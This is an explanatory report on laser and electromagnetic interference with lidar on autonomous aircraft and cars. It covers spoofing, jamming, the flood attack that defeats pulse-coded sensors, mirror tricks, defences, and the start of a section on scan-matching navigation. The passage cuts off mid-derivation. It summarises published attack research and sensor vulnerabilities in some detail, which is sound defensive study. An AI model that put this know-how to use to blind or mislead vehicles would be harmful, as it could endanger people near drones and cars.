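# Lidar interference in autonomous aircraft: how false terrain readings reach flight decisions, and how sensor redundancy limits the damage

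## How lidar works on an aircraft and what interference with it means

Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. The instrument fires a short pulse, detects the part that bounces back, and calculates the distance from the delay. Surveyors use it to map terrain from the air, and most developers of self-driving cars use it to detect other vehicles. Some autonomous aircraft, from delivery drones to full-size helicopters, rely on it to hold height, avoid obstacles, pick a landing site and keep track of their position. Wrong readings can send such an aircraft into the ground or a tree, and an adversary with a laser can cause them deliberately. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks repeatedly on car lidars but hardly at all in flight, so the case that aircraft are vulnerable rests partly on inference from the car results.

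### Timing a pulse of light

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Remote Sensing Principles*, a textbook chapter, give the relation behind almost all airborne lidar:

r = ct/2

Here r is the distance to the surface, c is the speed of light in air and t is the time between sending the pulse and receiving its echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from 100 m away arrives after about 667 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A timing error of 10 nanoseconds produces a distance error of 1.5 m, which matters far more to a drone in the last two metres of a descent than to a helicopter cruising at 300 m.

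The range formula does not account for the light's source. If sufficiently strong light of the right wavelength reaches the receiver a time t after a pulse is emitted, the instrument registers a surface at distance ct/2, where c is the speed of light. Every attack on lidar timing exploits this inability to distinguish sources.

Genuine echoes are also weak. Wang and colleagues derive the power that comes back from a single object, and with the losses gathered into one factor their equation reads

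$$P_r = P_t \cdot \frac{4}{\pi \beta^2 r^2} \cdot \rho A \cdot \frac{1}{\Omega r^2} \cdot \frac{\pi D^2}{4} \cdot \eta$$

P_t is the emitted power, β the spread of the beam, ρ the object's reflectance, A the area of the object inside the beam, Ω the solid angle into which it scatters light, D the diameter of the receiver and η the fraction of light that gets through the air and the instrument. For an object smaller than the spot of light, A is fixed and the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves one sixteenth of the power. Flat ground fills the spot, whose area grows with r². This cancels one of the two r² terms, so doubling the height above a field leaves a quarter of the power. Small, dark, distant objects therefore drop out of the data first, even without an attack.

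The pulse rate also limits how far lidar can measure. The instrument has to leave enough time for one echo to return before it sends the next pulse, or it may match an echo to the wrong pulse. At 100,000 pulses a second, the gap is 10 microseconds, which limits the range to about 1,500 m. A second design, phase-based lidar, sends a continuous beam of varying brightness and calculates distance from the shift in its pattern. It is precise but suits short distances, and most airborne systems use pulses.

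### From single readings to a point cloud

Each lidar beam measures along a single line of sight, so the instrument sweeps the beam to cover an area. Wang and colleagues describe four ways of doing this from the air. A swinging mirror traces a zigzag on the ground, with points denser at the edges than in the middle. A rotating prism produces even, parallel lines. Other scanners trace overlapping ellipses or send the light through a row of optical fibres. All of them leave gaps between measurements. Beams 0.2 degrees apart land about 17 cm apart at a distance of 50 m and about 35 cm apart at 100 m.

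A return is the reflected light that the lidar detects and turns into one distance reading. The software combines each return with the direction of the beam and the aircraft's position and orientation, which come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. The result is a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points. An error in the aircraft's assumed position or orientation moves every point, so a point can be wrong even when the lidar timed its return perfectly.

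A single pulse can also produce several echoes. Wang and colleagues describe a beam that strikes the edge of a building, where part of the light returns from the roof and the rest returns slightly later from the ground beside it. At a tree, light returns from the leaves, the branches and the soil below. The earliest instruments recorded one echo per pulse, while others record as many as five. When a pulse produces more echoes than the instrument can output, the firmware needs a rule for which to keep.

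Ouster's *Return Order*, a page in the American lidar maker's manual, describes how its current sensors apply that rule. They keep the two strongest echoes on each beam, and the user chooses whether to order them strongest first (the default), nearest first or farthest first. Ouster recommends nearest first for detecting obstacles and farthest first for mapping. If the user asks for only one return per beam, the firmware reports the first in the chosen order. Over woodland with 15 m trees, a drone's lidar set to nearest first measures down to the canopy. Set to farthest first, it may measure to the soil, and set to strongest first, it can switch between the two from one beam to the next. Each reading correctly measures a real surface, but the readings can differ by 15 m. When a false echo arrives alongside a true one, the chosen order also determines which of them a single-return output reports.

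Lidar sensors can be set to ignore very near objects. Ouster's *Minimum Range Threshold* gives a default of 50 cm, below which the sensor reports nothing, though users can lower it to 30 cm or zero. One purpose is to stop the vehicle's own body from appearing as an obstacle. Another reason is that the receiver picks up each pulse's reflection from the lidar's own window, which the electronics must separate from a real object close by, as the patent application *NEAR RANGE OBJECT DETECTION* (2025) describes. Some range sensors also have a blind zone at close range because their outgoing and incoming beams run through separate lenses and overlap only beyond a certain distance, as SICK's *Dual lens concept* explains. On the default setting, an aircraft's sensor 40 cm above the ground after touchdown reports no ground at all, so software cannot treat "no reading" as proof of either great height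 or a safe landing.

### Four jobs in flight

The simplest use of lidar on an aircraft is measuring height above the ground. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, for example, flies at up to 400 feet (about 120 m) and descends to about 13 feet to drop a parcel. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents in which lidar readings fed the software that judged whether the MK30 had landed. Amazon puts its drone deliveries at nearly 6,000 packages a day, according to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*.

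Obstacle mapping needs a wider view. The software combines lidar points into a map of occupied space and steers the aircraft around it. DJI's Matrice 400, an industrial drone that the Chinese manufacturer launched in 2025, uses a rotating lidar for this, together with radar and cameras. Thin objects are hard to detect, for the reason explained with the power equation. The MK30 that WXYZ reported on had struck a fibre-optic cable while climbing from a customer's garden.

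To choose a landing site, an aircraft searches the point cloud for a patch that is flat, smooth and clear. *Autonomous landing at unprepared sites by a full-scale helicopter* (Scherer, Chamberlain and Singh, 2012) reported that Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird had picked its own landing sites by lidar and landed on them. Among aircraft now in service, the MK30 has an onboard perception system that scans for a clear spot in an emergency, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The article does not name the sensors involved.

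Position tracking matches the latest point cloud against earlier ones or a stored map to compute how far the aircraft has moved. It matters most where satellite signals do not reach. The Elios 3, a caged inspection drone from the Swiss company Flyability, uses lidar this way inside tanks, tunnels and mines.

One lidar can do several of these jobs. Scherer and colleagues count it as a merit of their design that the same lidar served both obstacle avoidance and landing-site selection. Sharing the sensor saves weight, but it also means that corrupted readings can cause errors in obstacle positions and landing-site assessment at the same time.

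### From a reading to a movement

*SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the sensors of cars, drones and warehouse vehicles, divides a robotic vehicle's software into perception, planning and control. Perception uses sensor data to estimate the vehicle's operation states, such as its position and speed, and its environment states, such as nearby obstacles. Planning works out a route to the goal and, from moment to moment, the next step along it. Control converts that step into commands for motors and control surfaces. As the vehicle moves, its sensors take new readings and the process repeats.

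On most aircraft, software called a state estimator, usually a Kalman filter, tracks position, height and speed. It predicts these values a fraction of a second ahead, then corrects the prediction with each new sensor reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the innovation. Suppose a drone is set to hold a height of 20 m, and the estimator predicts a lidar reading of 20 m but receives 18 m. The innovation is −2 m. The filter multiplies it by a gain between 0 and 1, which sets how much weight the reading gets relative to the prediction. With a gain of 0.3, the height estimate drops to 19.4 m and the controller adds thrust. If the lidar keeps reading 2 m short and nothing else corrects the estimate, the drone settles at a true height of 22 m with an estimate of 20 m. If the lidar reads 2 m long instead, the drone settles at 18 m, which is worse above trees.

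Short readings are also dangerous because software uses height to decide which phase of flight the aircraft is in. On 16 December 2024, at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and fell. Four minutes later a second one did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal, faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors, as designed for a real landing. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, which draws on the same Bloomberg report as Claims Journal, earlier models had "squat switches", metal prongs that confirmed contact with the ground, but Amazon had removed them.

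The split between operation and environment states affects how far the evidence from cars applies to aircraft. In Xu and colleagues' table of attacks that reach a vehicle's actions, every lidar attack acts on environment states, making the car's software detect an obstacle that is not there or miss one that is. An aircraft that takes its own height or position from lidar is also vulnerable through operation states, where a false reading can enter the control loop without passing through object-recognition software. Xu and colleagues counted 103 combinations of sensor, function and route through the software that an attacker might use. Earlier work had tried 26 of these, and the other 77 included ways to shift a vehicle's estimated location through its lidar.

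Aircraft rarely depend on lidar alone, and the other sources of height and position fail in different ways:

- A radar altimeter times the reflection of radio waves from the surface, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that at low level it is more accurate than a barometric altimeter.
- A barometer infers altitude from air pressure, relative to a reference level, and does not register a hill rising underneath.
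- Satellite navigation computes position and altitude from the timing of signals from several satellites, which buildings can block and a transmitter on the ground can imitate.
- Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal, but small errors add up within seconds or minutes.
- Cameras let software estimate motion, and sometimes height, from how the image changes, given light and visible texture.
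- A stored terrain map gives the elevation of the ground at each location, so that altitude minus elevation yields height, provided the position is right and nobody has since built or planted anything there.

Only the lidar and the radar altimeter measure the distance to the ground directly. Checking that distance against the barometer or the satellite receiver requires the terrain map, so errors in the map affect the comparison.

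### Interference, and what looks like it

Interference is any deliberate act that changes what a lidar reports. It includes jamming, which swamps the sensor so that its readings become random or disappear, and spoofing, which makes the sensor report specific false readings that look genuine. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) defines a spoofing attack as injecting a deceptive physical signal into the sensor, which registers it as real because it arrives through the same channel as the real signal. The attacker doesn't need access to the vehicle's computers.

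Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their survey because they consider it crude and generally easy to detect. That is reasonable for a study of cars, since a car that loses its lidar can stop. A drone that detects the loss at a height of 30 m still has to land, and may need the lidar to do so. Xu and colleagues also count it as lidar spoofing when an attacker shapes or places real objects so that recognition software misreads them. In those cases the lidar measures distances correctly, and the error arises when the software interprets them.

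At the level of the point cloud, interference produces three kinds of error. A false return is a reading of a surface that is not there. A missing return is the absence of a reading from a surface that is there. A shifted return places a real surface at the wrong distance, and on a sensor that reports one return per beam it amounts to losing the true reading and gaining a false one. The consequences depend on the job:

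| Error | Height above ground | Obstacle map | Landing site | Position tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False return | Height reads too low; the aircraft climbs or registers a landing | The aircraft swerves or stops for empty air | Software rejects a good site | Matching may lock on to shapes that do not exist |
| Missing return | No height, or the height of whatever lies beyond | A wire or tree vanishes | An obstruction or a hole goes unseen | Fewer points to match, so more drift |
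| Shifted return | A steady offset, high or low | An obstacle in the wrong place | A slope looks flat, or the reverse | The estimated position slides |

Weather, dirt, sunlight and faults can cause the same errors as deliberate interference. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes a test in which a person carried targets of 5, 50 and 90 per cent reflectivity through a fog chamber while researchers recorded where four lidars stopped detecting them. Even the most reflective target disappeared at shorter range as the fog thickened. On an aircraft, this would mean missing returns from the ground or a wall ahead. Sunlight adds noise, and Wang and colleagues note that lidar performs poorly on bright days. Ouster acknowledges that dust or water on a sensor's window will always partly obscure its view. Amazon suspended its drone flights in January 2025 over concern that desert dust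 in Arizona was affecting the altitude sensors, FLYING reports.

The Pendleton crashes show how hard it can be to identify a cause, even afterwards. According to Bloomberg, in the Claims Journal reprint, the NTSB found that a software update had made the lidars more prone to errors in rain. FLYING reports that the board's final report found no rain in the area that day. A copy of the accident record, RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and does not mention lidar or rain. The accounts agree that the altitude reading was false and that the update was involved. The claim that lidar was involved rests on Bloomberg's reading of the investigation documents, and rain's involvement looks doubtful.

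Some clues help separate an attack from an accident. Fog and dust usually degrade many beams at once and affect cameras too, while a sensor fault tends to follow the aircraft from place to place. A laser on the ground works only within its line of sight, so its effects should start and stop as the aircraft enters and leaves it. None of these clues is reliable enough to act on in the second or two that a low-flying drone may have, and a careful attacker could imitate the natural pattern. Failures close together in time and place can also suggest sabotage where there was none. At Pendleton, two identical aircraft fell four minutes apart over the same airfield, and the link between them was a software update.

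## False and missing returns: the laser experiments on car lidars

Investigators of the Pendleton crashes had to work out a cause from two wrecked drones, whereas researchers running laser experiments choose the interference, record the point cloud and count the points that appear or vanish. Almost all of these experiments use lidars made for cars, and most test whether recognition software reports a nonexistent vehicle or misses a real pedestrian. The first attacks on today's spinning lidars produced ten false points. By 2025 a team could hide a pedestrian from the lidar of a car approaching at 60 km/h.

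### From ten false points to thousands

In 2015 Petit and colleagues relayed a lidar's own pulses back to it after a delay. Because a relayed pulse can only arrive late, every false point appeared farther away than the attacker. In 2017 Shin, Kim and colleagues overcame this limit in *Illusion and Dazzle*. They attacked Velodyne's VLP-16, a spinning 16-beam sensor that fires on a fixed schedule. An attacker who knows the schedule can prepare a false echo for a pulse that the sensor has not yet fired. With the laser 12 m away, false points appeared between the laser and the lidar.

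Shin and colleagues never produced more than ten false points at once, in a strip two degrees wide, but they argued that this was already dangerous. At 55 m, the braking distance of a car at 60 mph, two degrees spans 1.9 m, about the width of a vehicle. They did not test whether recognition software would accept ten points as a vehicle.

The same team also tried jamming the sensor. Weak light filled a sector of the scan with random points, while strong light blinded a sector completely and made a metal plate about 40 cm square disappear from the data. Strong light that hit the sensor's curved window at an angle also produced false points in directions away from the source. The researchers suspected refraction or reflection in the glass but could not take the sensor apart to check.

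Later groups produced more false points. Sun and colleagues reached about 200 in 2020 and arranged them to resemble a distant or half-hidden car, which recognition software accepts from few points. In 2023 *PLA-LiDAR*, by Jin and colleagues, reported up to 4,200 points, on two lidars and at distances of up to 15 m. A real car close in front fills about 15 degrees of the scan with roughly 2,000 points. An attacker limited to 200 therefore has to exploit a weakness in the software, but one who can place 4,200 may be able to draw the whole car, which a defence that looks for suspiciously sparse objects would miss.

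### Hiding a real obstacle

A laser can hide a pedestrian from a lidar even though it cannot stop light from bouncing off them. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that places a strong false echo in the zone close to the sensor where the lidar or the driving software discards every point. A lidar set to report the strongest echo keeps the false echo instead of the pedestrian's, the filter deletes it, and the output has no point for that beam. Switching the VLP-16 to record two echoes per beam did not help, because the real echo was still missing from the output.

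Indoors, at 2.5 m, the attack removed the points from a sector 45 degrees wide. Outdoors, it weakened with distance out to 10 m, the longest range tested, and removed fewer points by day than by night. The most quoted result, a 92.7 per cent success rate on a moving vehicle, came from a modest test. A car with the lidar on its roof drove at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m ahead. The attack removed at least 90 per cent of the cone's points 92.7 per cent of the time, and all of them 83.6 per cent of the time. Imprecise aiming caused the failures.

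Cao and colleagues then simulated the attack on 200 pedestrians and vehicles from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. They passed the altered lidar data, with unaltered camera images, to three systems that combine the two sensors. When the attack covered half of the angle needed to erase a pedestrian completely, pedestrian detection fell to 4 per cent in all three systems, from 73, 80 and 63 per cent. The intact camera images did not prevent this because of the systems' fusion rules, which a later section explains. In a driving simulator, the car hit obstacles even when the attack hid them for only 40 per cent of the journey.

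All of this depended on predicting when the lidar would fire. The VLP-16 dates from 2016, and newer designs vary their timing.

### Nine sensors instead of one

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), presented at a security conference in early 2024, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested how far results on the VLP-16 apply to other lidars. They studied nine models, three of the older generation and six newer ones. On the VLP-16, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, in daylight and at distances of up to 10 m. They also drew recognisable shapes, including a car, a person and lettering. Each point landed about 10 cm from its intended distance, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 cm from one scan to the next.

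Of the sensors compared, only the VLP-16 let an attacker control the shape that the false points formed. A slightly later Velodyne model fires two beams at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance and the attacker loses control of the shape. The newer sensors either vary the interval between pulses or mark their pulses with a code, and both features defeat attacks that rely on predicting the pulses. Much of the earlier research assumed that an attacker could draw any shape, and tested that assumption on the VLP-16.

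The newer sensors were still open to jamming. If the attacker floods the sensor with pulses, one of them is likely to arrive during every measurement, and the attacker no longer needs to know the schedule. Sato and colleagues call this a removal attack, and on most sensors it did remove things:

| Lidar | Protective feature | Points removed by jamming | Share removed in the affected sector |
|---|---|---|---|
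| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 5,358 | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 8,778 | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | about 19,200 | 80% |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | about 206,000 | 91% |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 4,108 | 25% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 44% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse code | 113 | 2% |

The Helios figure is low mainly because that sensor covers an unusually tall field of view. In the central part, where cars and people appear, the loss was similar to that of the other sensors. The Ouster figure reflects a mismatch in wavelength between the sensor and the researchers' laser, so it doesn't show that the sensor would withstand a better-matched laser.

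In an outdoor test, jamming hid five parked cars from the detector in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, for more than ten seconds. The team also simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one, with ten trials for each distance at which jamming began. Cars with the VLP-16 or Helios lidar never crashed when jamming began 10 m from the obstacle, because the software had already detected the obstacle and begun to brake. They crashed every time when jamming began 18 m away, or 1.6 seconds at that speed, or farther. The car with the XT32 lidar, which codes its pulses, never crashed, and in 2024 pulse coding looked like a good defence against jamming.

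### A car at 60 km/h

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, published by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in 2025, dealt with speed, distance and the pulse code. In its tests on a private road, a car with a lidar on its roof drove at 10 to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and the attack began from the roadside at about 110 m. Earlier work on moving targets had reached only about 5 km/h and 15 m.

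The researchers also found a way to defeat the code. The coded sensors seem to send two pulses per measurement, vary the gap between them, and accept an echo only if its gap matches. If the attacking laser fires pulses densely enough, some match the gap by chance. In the laboratory, ordinary jamming removed at most about 20 per cent of the points from two coded sensors. The denser version removed 96 per cent from the XT32 and all of them from a second model, the Hesai AT128, within a window large enough to cover a car. Outdoors, it hid a real car 12 m from the XT32 in 98 per cent of scans over 15 seconds.

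The road tests are weaker evidence against coded sensors than the headline suggests. At 60 km/h the results were as follows, with the detector's performance without any laser for comparison:

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Livox Horizon (no code): attack succeeded | Pedestrian detected with no attack | Hesai AT128 (coded): attack succeeded | Pedestrian detected with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
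| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

The attack on the Horizon clearly worked at 20 to 40 m, where the detector found the pedestrian reliably without the laser and almost never with it. The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 m. With the AT128, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 m even without the laser, so a 50 per cent success rate there may not show that the attack had any effect. The effect is clear beyond 50 m, where the detector always found the pedestrian without the laser and never with it. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success rate at short range to scans in which their equipment failed to pick up the lidar's light, which the denser attack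 needs as a cue.

Speed made little difference to the attack between 10 and 60 km/h, but the car at 60 km/h only recorded lidar data and did not use it to drive. To test the full chain from laser to steering, the team used a small self-driving vehicle with the older VLP-32c lidar and Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without interference, it stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car. Under jamming, at 5 km/h, it drove into the inflatable car. When the team injected a false wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, it stopped and stayed there until the attack ended. None of these experiments made a vehicle crash while it was steering by a coded lidar, although the separate results make that plausible.

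### Mirrors and radio interference

A flat mirror can interfere with a lidar without an attacking laser. It redirects the lidar's pulse onto another object, and the echo returns by the same path. The sensor calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 20 m away and the wall it reflects is 15 m from the mirror, the sensor reports a surface 35 m away, behind the mirror. The mirror can therefore hide whatever it covers and create a false object behind it. Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested this outdoors in 2025 with a commercial lidar and a vehicle running Autoware, and produced both phantom and concealed obstacles.

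An attacker's mirror returns the lidar's own light, with the right timing and code, so the light passes every check for genuine pulses. The false reading can still be detected from its geometry, for example when a wall appears underground or another sensor cannot find the object. Calm water and glass façades cause the same errors without an attacker, and survey drone pilots encounter both.

Radio waves can disturb a lidar without passing through its optics. Shin and colleagues' 2017 classification of sensor attacks has a separate category for those that enter between the sensing element and the rest of the electronics, such as interference induced in the wire between a sensor and its amplifier. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025), by Jin and colleagues, tested electromagnetic attacks on five commercial lidars. The interference disturbed the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the beam-steering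 parts. Its effects included scattered, added and missing points, and in some cases the lidar switched itself off. A pulse code checks arriving light, so it gives little assurance about a disturbance that starts in the wiring. Shielding and filtering are the direct remedies. If the lidar shuts down, the aircraft can at least detect the failure and respond.

### What the countermeasures stop

**Randomised timing.** Lidar makers introduced it so that neighbouring sensors would not confuse one another. The sensor varies the moment at which it fires, and a false echo prepared for the expected moment lands at the wrong distance. By the range formula, an error of Δt in the firing time shifts the false point by cΔt/2. In the nine-lidar study, Sato and colleagues model where a false point ends up as

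$$x' = x + (\delta_{rand} + \delta_{inner} + \delta_{inter})\,g(x)$$

Here x is the position the attacker wants and g(x) is the direction of the beam, since a false echo can move a point only towards or away from the sensor. δ_inner is the error of about 10 cm that differs from point to point, δ_inter is the error of about 35 cm that the whole shape shares in one scan, and δ_rand is the error from the random timing. The measured spread of δ_rand ranged from 1.5 m on the Helios to 110 m on the Pixell, a lidar from the Canadian company LeddarTech, and was 33 m on the Ouster.

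In simulation, random timing cut the success rate of false cars from between 80 and 100 per cent to between 16 and 34 per cent on average, across five detectors trained on the KITTI recordings. The benefit depended heavily on the detector, and one design trained on another public dataset, nuScenes, accepted the scattered points as a car every time. It could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which also made real cars hard to hide from it. A detector that needs more points is harder to fool with false objects but misses real ones more easily. Random timing also gave some protection against jamming, even though a flood of pulses does not need to match the lidar's timing. Sato and colleagues found that jamming hid a car from the detectors 35 per cent less often on average with the Helios than with the VLP-16. But in the driving simulation the Helios car still crashed about as often as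 the VLP-16 car.

Pulse codes stop a spoofer from preparing a fake echo in advance and make jamming harder, as the XT32 results showed. They did much less to stop false objects. About 100 false points still got through, and Sato and colleagues found that the codes lowered the success rate of injecting a fake car by only 3 percentage points on average. The 2025 flood attack then defeated the codes in current sensors almost completely.

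A longer code would be harder to match by chance, but it would shorten the sensor's range. Eye-safety rules cap the laser's power over time, so a sensor that sends N pulses per measurement has to give each of them 1/N of the power. Over flat ground the echo weakens with the square of distance, so the range shrinks to 1/√N of its single-pulse value, and four pulses would halve it. The echo from a small object such as a wire weakens with the fourth power of distance, so four pulses would leave about 70 per cent of the range. Sato and colleagues suggest wavelengths around 1,550 nanometres, which the eye tolerates better, as one way around the power limit. Shin and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulse relays the code with it, whatever its length, and can still make surfaces appear farther away than the attacker's position.

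Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar, a coherent design, sends a steady beam whose frequency rises and falls, and mixes the returning light with a sample of the outgoing beam. Only light that closely matches the sample produces a signal, so the receiver should reject most stray pulses from another laser. The design also measures a surface's speed along the beam, which gives software a second quantity to check. In principle it resists most of the pulse attacks described so far, but the evidence is thin. The nine lidars Sato and colleagues tested included no coherent lidar and none operating at 1,550 nanometres, and the moving-vehicle tests did not include a coherent lidar either. A strong enough light could still overload the receiver, and a mirror works as well against this design as against pulsed lidar.

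Consistency checks test whether a point cloud is physically possible. A solid object casts a shadow, a region behind it with no returns, so a shadow with no object in front suggests that someone has removed one from the data. Cao and colleagues showed that two existing checks failed against their removal attack. One of them, designed to reject false cars, slightly helped the attack because it also discarded the last few genuine points of a partly erased obstacle. The team then proposed two checks of its own, including an improved shadow check that caught 91.2 per cent of attacks but raised a false alarm on 17.5 per cent of clean scans. At ten scans a second, that is nearly two false alarms every second.

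Their second check looks for any gap wider than one degree in the full circle of the scan where no beam returned anything. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and wrongly flagged only 0.02 per cent of more than 7,000 clean scenes, about one in 5,000. On a sensor running continuously, that would still mean a false alarm roughly every eight minutes, if the scenes are typical. The check takes about 8 milliseconds per scan. It cannot find added objects, and it would also miss jamming that leaves scattered points behind. To detect jamming, Sato and colleagues suggest looking for patches of random distances, which are rare in natural scenes.

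These checks can detect that something is wrong, but they can't recover the missing pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do so. For each beam, a lidar receives a full record of light intensity over time but keeps only the peak. Under jamming, the peak comes from the attacker's laser, but the weaker genuine echo is often still in the full record. Modern lidars also read several beams at once. The attacker's light spreads wider than the sensor and reaches all of those receivers at the same time and in the same pattern, while genuine echoes differ because each beam strikes a different surface.

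Subtracting the signal that the receivers had in common left attack pulses behind and wrongly flagged many genuine ones. Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to label each moment in the record as background, genuine echo or attack. Their method then masks the attack pulses and looks for the peak again. They trained the network only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a lidar they had built with a major supplier. The method recovered 92 per cent of the vehicles that jamming had hidden when the sensor was stationary, and 73 per cent when it was driving. It needs the raw record, which most lidars do not output, and it cannot recover an echo if the light completely saturates the receiver.

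### From the road to the air

Searches of the published literature found no laser attack on the lidar of an aircraft in flight, though military tests and unpublished work by manufacturers would not turn up in them. The closest link to aircraft is the sensor itself. Shin and colleagues chose the VLP-16 partly because Velodyne was selling it for drones as well as cars, and its receiver is the same on either. The sensor-level findings (ambiguous light sources, predictable timing, codes that a flood of pulses can match) therefore carry over with few reservations, but the success rates do not, because they depend on where the car was, how it moved and what its software did with the points.

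The longest-range demonstration began at 110 m. The MK30 flies at 120 m or lower, so a delivery drone like it spends much of its flight at distances from the ground comparable to those in the road tests. A helicopter cruising at 300 m doesn't come that close to the ground until it approaches to land.

Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known, constant height, so the laser had to follow only side-to-side movement. An aircraft also climbs, banks and pitches, and it can cross the view of someone on the ground much faster. Seen from the roadside, the direction to the test car changed by roughly 2 to 4 degrees a second when the car was 30 m away. The direction to a drone passing 50 m overhead at 15 m/s changes by about 17 degrees a second. The finding that speed hardly mattered up to 60 km/h comes from a car driving almost straight towards the laser, so it is weak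 evidence about an aircraft passing by. It is more relevant to a hover or a vertical descent, where the aircraft barely moves.

A lidar accepts light mainly from the direction in which it is pointed. The beams of a roof-mounted car lidar sweep the roadside on every turn, while a narrow downward-looking rangefinder faces only the patch of ground beneath it. If the rangefinder had the 2-degree acceptance angle that Shin and colleagues measured for the VLP-16, that patch would be less than 2 m across from a height of 50 m, and a drone flying at 10 m/s would cross it in under 0.2 seconds. Designers should not rely too much on this narrow view, because the later experiments, with better optics, produced false points across more than 80 degrees of the VLP-16's scan. A lidar that searches a wide area for a landing site also faces far more of the ground.

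No car experiment measured the effect of vibration in a way that is useful for rotorcraft. Vibration would probably interrupt an attack, since it keeps slightly changing the sensor's position and direction. But interruptions do not guarantee safety. In the simulated Helios crashes, the detector briefly found the stationary car in the last two seconds, then lost it again, and the collision still happened.

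Software reports an object only when a car lidar returns hundreds or thousands of false points, but a single-beam rangefinder delivers one number at a time, so one false echo is enough to replace it. A single-beam sensor also can't use the gap check, the scatter check across a patch of points or the comparison between receivers, because all three need neighbouring beams. It can only compare readings over time. Random timing makes false readings easier to catch this way if it scatters them widely enough. If false heights scatter by 1.5 m around a wrong value, as on the Helios, and the errors are independent, a height filter with the gain of 0.3 used earlier reduces the scatter to about 0.6 m but keeps the wrong average. With a scatter of 33 m, as on the Ouster, most readings would be so far from the filter's prediction that even a crude limit would reject them.

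The gap check works for a car because, in almost every direction, some beam hits the road or a building. But many beams from a scanning lidar on an aircraft point at open sky, or at ground beyond the sensor's range, and return nothing. To tell whether an empty sector is suspicious, the aircraft would need to predict which beams should have hit the ground, using its height, its attitude and a terrain map. Aircraft also have to detect wires from only a handful of points, and a detector set to avoid missing them will probably also accept a handful of false points as a real object.

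In the simulations at 40 km/h, about 1.6 seconds of jamming before impact was enough to make the crash certain, and an injected wall could trigger hard braking within a few scans. For aircraft, the time needed would depend on their software. A corrupted height that feeds a control loop does harm only until the error ends and the aircraft recovers, but near the ground there may be no time to recover. An error that triggers a decision the software cannot reverse is worse. At Pendleton the motors stopped once the software had registered a landing, and correct readings a second later could not have restarted them in time. An error must last longer to cause harm if the software requires a longer run of consistent readings, or agreement from a sensor that does not use light, before the aircraft acts.

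A multirotor drone that stops for a false wall, as the test vehicle did, drains its battery while it hovers. It therefore needs a rule for how long to wait and where to go if the wall does not move.

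## Wrong position: attacks on navigation by lidar map

False lidar points can stop a drone in mid-air if its software mistakes them for an obstacle. They can also corrupt the drone's estimate of its own position, even if they do not resemble an object or lie in the flight path. Position tracking uses the whole point cloud, including the walls and trees behind the aircraft that an obstacle detector ignores. Where buildings or a jammer block satellite signals, lidar may be the only sensor that limits the drift of the inertial sensors.

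### How scan matching works

Lidar navigation depends on scan matching, which finds the position and orientation (together, the pose) at which the newest scan best fits earlier scans or a stored map. Software that builds the map as it travels performs simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). For every scan it repeats the same steps:

1. It predicts the current pose from the previous one, using the last known speed or the inertial sensors.
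2. It places the new points in the map at that pose and pairs each with the nearest mapped point or surface. It discards pairs that lie too far apart.
3. It calculates the small change of pose that most reduces the squared distances between the pairs.
4. It applies the change, pairs the points again and repeats until the pose settles. The result is the starting point for the next scan.

For a new point p_i paired with a mapped surface that passes through q_i and faces in direction n_i, the distance to be reduced is

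$$e_i = n_i \cdot (R\,p_i + t - q_i)$$

where R is the vehicle's estimated orientation and t its estimated position. If J_i describes how e_i changes as the pose changes, the correction in step 3 is

$$\delta = -H^{-1}b, \qquad H = \sum_i J_i^T J_i, \qquad b = \sum_i J_i^T e_i$$

H is a six-by-six matrix, with three dimensions for position and three for orientation. Its eigenvalues measure how tightly the scene constrains the pose in each direction. Dividing by an eigenvalue close to zero turns a tiny error into a large correction.

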